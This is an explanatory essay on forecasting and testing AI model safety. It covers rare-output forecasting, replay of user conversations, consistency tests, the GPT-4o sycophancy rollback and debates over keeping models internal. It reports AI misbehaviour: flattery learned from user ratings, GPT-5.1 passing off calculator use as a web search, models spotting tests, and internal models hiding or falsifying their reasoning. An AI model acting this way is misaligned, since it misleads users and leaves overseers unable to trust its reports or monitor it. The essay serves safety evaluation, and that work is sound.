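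According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and PyRAT support transformers, the type of network behind most language models. But the transformers in the competition classify small images and have only two or three layers.

Checking every rewording of a prompt is possible only for very short texts. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four acceptable substitutes, there are 5^20 versions, or about 10^14. At a million versions a second, checking them all would take about three years. A 200-word prompt would have about 10^140 versions, which is still a tiny fraction of all possible texts.

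A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, none of them exactly zero, and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Unless developers exclude the least likely tokens, the model can therefore produce any text, however rarely, so it can't meet a specification that it never outputs a particular sentence. A useful specification has to limit the probability of that sentence instead, and developers currently estimate this probability from samples.

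### Forecasting rare outputs

Safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use near misses in testing to forecast failures in deployment. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still have a one in 10,000 chance of answering it. If the unwanted output is a specific text, researchers can calculate its probability with a single run of the model instead of sampling thousands of answers.

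The method then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in the test. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−log p(n) = C · n^(−k),

and they fit C and k to the ten highest probabilities in the test. This is a form of extreme value theory in which the shape parameter ξ is fixed at 0. The following made-up example starts from a test of 1,000 queries:

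| Share of queries | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 10^−8 | measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 10^−4 | measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 10^−2 | forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 10^−1 | forecast |

The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The developer should therefore expect one of 100,000 queries to succeed in 10 percent of attempts, even though probably none of the 1,000 tested queries succeeded. The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the second measurement were 10^−5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

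Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they used another AI model to write 100,000 queries, made forecasts from small subsets, and checked the forecasts against the remaining queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

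Across all the sample sizes tested, the share was 72 percent, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method is therefore usually informative but occasionally far off. It underestimated the danger in 34 percent of cases, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries underestimated it in 72 percent.

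A model can also be risky when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If a million queries each have a one in a million chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, although the same information can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 complete answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50 percent.

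In a less hostile test, a model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under 100,000 sets of instructions from app developers. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points for questions where none of the tested instructions had made the model more likely than not to choose the unwanted answer, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

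None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running all of them. The test queries and the later ones also came from the same source, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model and that people find new uses for it.

A developer may also want to see what a rare behaviour looks like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of generating realistic examples. The obvious way is to sample answers until the behaviour appears, which takes about a million attempts if it occurs once in a million answers. No earlier training method did better than collecting some examples this way and training a copy of the model on them.

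### Replaying real conversations

Developers with millions of users can test a new model on what those users recently asked. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to do this. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow such use, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. It then counts how often the new replies show each kind of unwanted behaviour to forecast the rates after release. After release, the company can repeat the count on real traffic and check the forecast.

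OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with its GPT-5 series from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded its predictions for 20 unwanted behaviours in advance so that they could not be adjusted afterwards. The predictions for the other models were retrospective. The median error was a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 messages would mean a true rate of about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

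*Predicting LLM safety before release* reports how often the GPT-5.4 forecasts correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, forecasts from replay were correct 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for forecasts from a test set of deliberately difficult prompts, which is little better than chance. Difficult prompts can reveal that a failure is possible, but their mix is too different from ordinary use to show how common it will be.

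Replay can also reveal behaviour nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. OpenAI says an automated search of replayed conversations would have found the behaviour before release. This is weaker evidence than an actual discovery, because the company already knew about the behaviour when it ran the study.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that rate could still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. A replay of one million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million.

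OpenAI replays only one reply per conversation, so the results do not show how people would have reacted to it. Silent trials of driving software have the same limitation. Users may also bring different requests to a more capable model. In this study, however, more of the error came from imperfect imitation of the real system, such as web searches that return different results later. OpenAI expects this kind of error to be easier to fix.

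Agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, are harder to replay because repeating their actions on live systems could do damage. OpenAI therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original files and records of earlier tool use, a program classifying runs as real or simulated did no better than chance.

Outside researchers lack access to private conversations. As a substitute, OpenAI tested about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users volunteered. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. This is accurate enough to detect large changes in common behaviours, but people who agree to publish their chats probably leave out the sensitive ones.

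### Consistency across repeats and rewording

In most tests, a model gets each question once, while users ask it many times and in many forms. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. Sampling stability means a model makes similar choices when given the same prompt again, and perturbation stability means its choices do not depend on irrelevant details of the prompt.

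If a model's results are unstable, they do not predict its behaviour even under the conditions of the test. A single score may not show this instability. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get five tries in a row right only about 86 percent of the time.

Consistency also varies between models with similar scores. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) ran the same 25 engineering problems three times. GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 every time. GPT-6-Sol solved only 16 in all three runs, although the uncertainty ranges of the two models' first scores overlapped.

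Tests with repeated and reworded prompts are the closest practical counterpart to a proof of local robustness. They work on the largest models and on real sentences, but they check only a few variants of each question and can miss failures on the others.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model excessively agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

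OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured flattery, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive numbers and released the update.

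OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of exposure affected a very large number of people.

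This case supports the use of field data, since two days of wide use revealed a fault, flattery, that the tests had missed. But the small trial also produced field data, and its result was misleading. The trial recorded whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. More users in the same trial would only have made that result more certain.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk that a model would flatter users for some time, but the release tests did not cover it. The company later added tests for flattery, decided that problems of this kind could block a release, and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

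### The dispute over gradual release

OpenAI concluded from the episode that it cannot predict every problem and that real use helps reveal the subtler ones. One reason is that people's use of the product changes. The company says many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was much less common a year earlier. Developers writing tests before that change would have had little reason to cover such advice. Each release also produces the conversations that developers need to replay when testing the next model.

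Releasing a model in stages limits the harm from failures that developers have not yet found. In a stage of 100,000 conversations, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 should appear about ten times, and developers can correct it before expanding the release. A failure that occurs once in a million will probably not appear until a later stage, when many more people are using the model.

Learning from field data works for harms that developers can stop and repair. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in a day, but nobody can take back instructions for a biological weapon once someone has copied them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. The first recorded case of an irreversible harm may be the catastrophe itself, so developers would have to learn from near misses, such as the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues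 measured.

Some users also look for failures on purpose. If a prompt has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, an ordinary user will almost certainly never see that answer, but someone who submits the prompt a million times probably will. Once that person finds a wording that works one time in ten and publishes it, the earlier failure rate no longer applies. Driverless cars in ordinary traffic don't face the same problem, because few people deliberately search for situations that make them crash. Attempts to defeat a model's safeguards are useful field data if developers detect them. Replaying recorded traffic cannot test a model against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which is one reason OpenAI continues to employ people to attack its models before release.

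A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes laboratory results less trustworthy and strengthens the case for field data. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled traditional tests as tests almost 100 percent of the time, compared with 5.4 percent for real conversations and 5.1 percent for replayed ones. Replay therefore largely avoids the problem.

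Replay and real use help only if the people reading the records can recognise misbehaviour. OpenAI detects some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and acknowledges that this will fail if future models reason less legibly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from unnamed sources that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it. The records of such a model could therefore appear clean even if it had misbehaved.

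### Models kept for internal use

Mills's Axios article of 24 November 2026 draws on more than two dozen sources. They told her that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be safely released. Staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills that it has new safety requirements that could slow releases.

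Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse, but it also removes most of the field data. To simulate internal use of GPT-5.5, OpenAI used 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to GPT-5.4. If a record of that size contained no serious failures, the rate of serious failures would be below one in 40,000 tasks by the 3/t rule. The record would provide little evidence about uses that employees of an AI company don't have for the model, such as asking for medical advice in a crisis.

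An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic's *Risk Report* judges catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from internal use, for the kinds of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) it considers most relevant here. Holding a model back therefore leaves it where Anthropic sees more of this danger and fewer people watch what it does.

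The same report argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, partly from experience with earlier Anthropic models. This assumes that evidence from one model applies to the next, as assessors of driverless cars assume when they carry mileage over between software versions. The inference is reliable only to the extent that the versions are similar. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's most capable model in July 2026, which the report calls "Model 2", was available only internally.

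METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

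METR's first review was light. It was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. For a second review in November, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

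Confidence based on limited capability weakens as models get stronger. Mills describes an option in which companies keep their strongest models in-house and give outsiders access only through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. This would resemble limiting a driverless car to a narrow operational design domain. It would produce some field data from outside the company, but only about the uses the products allow.
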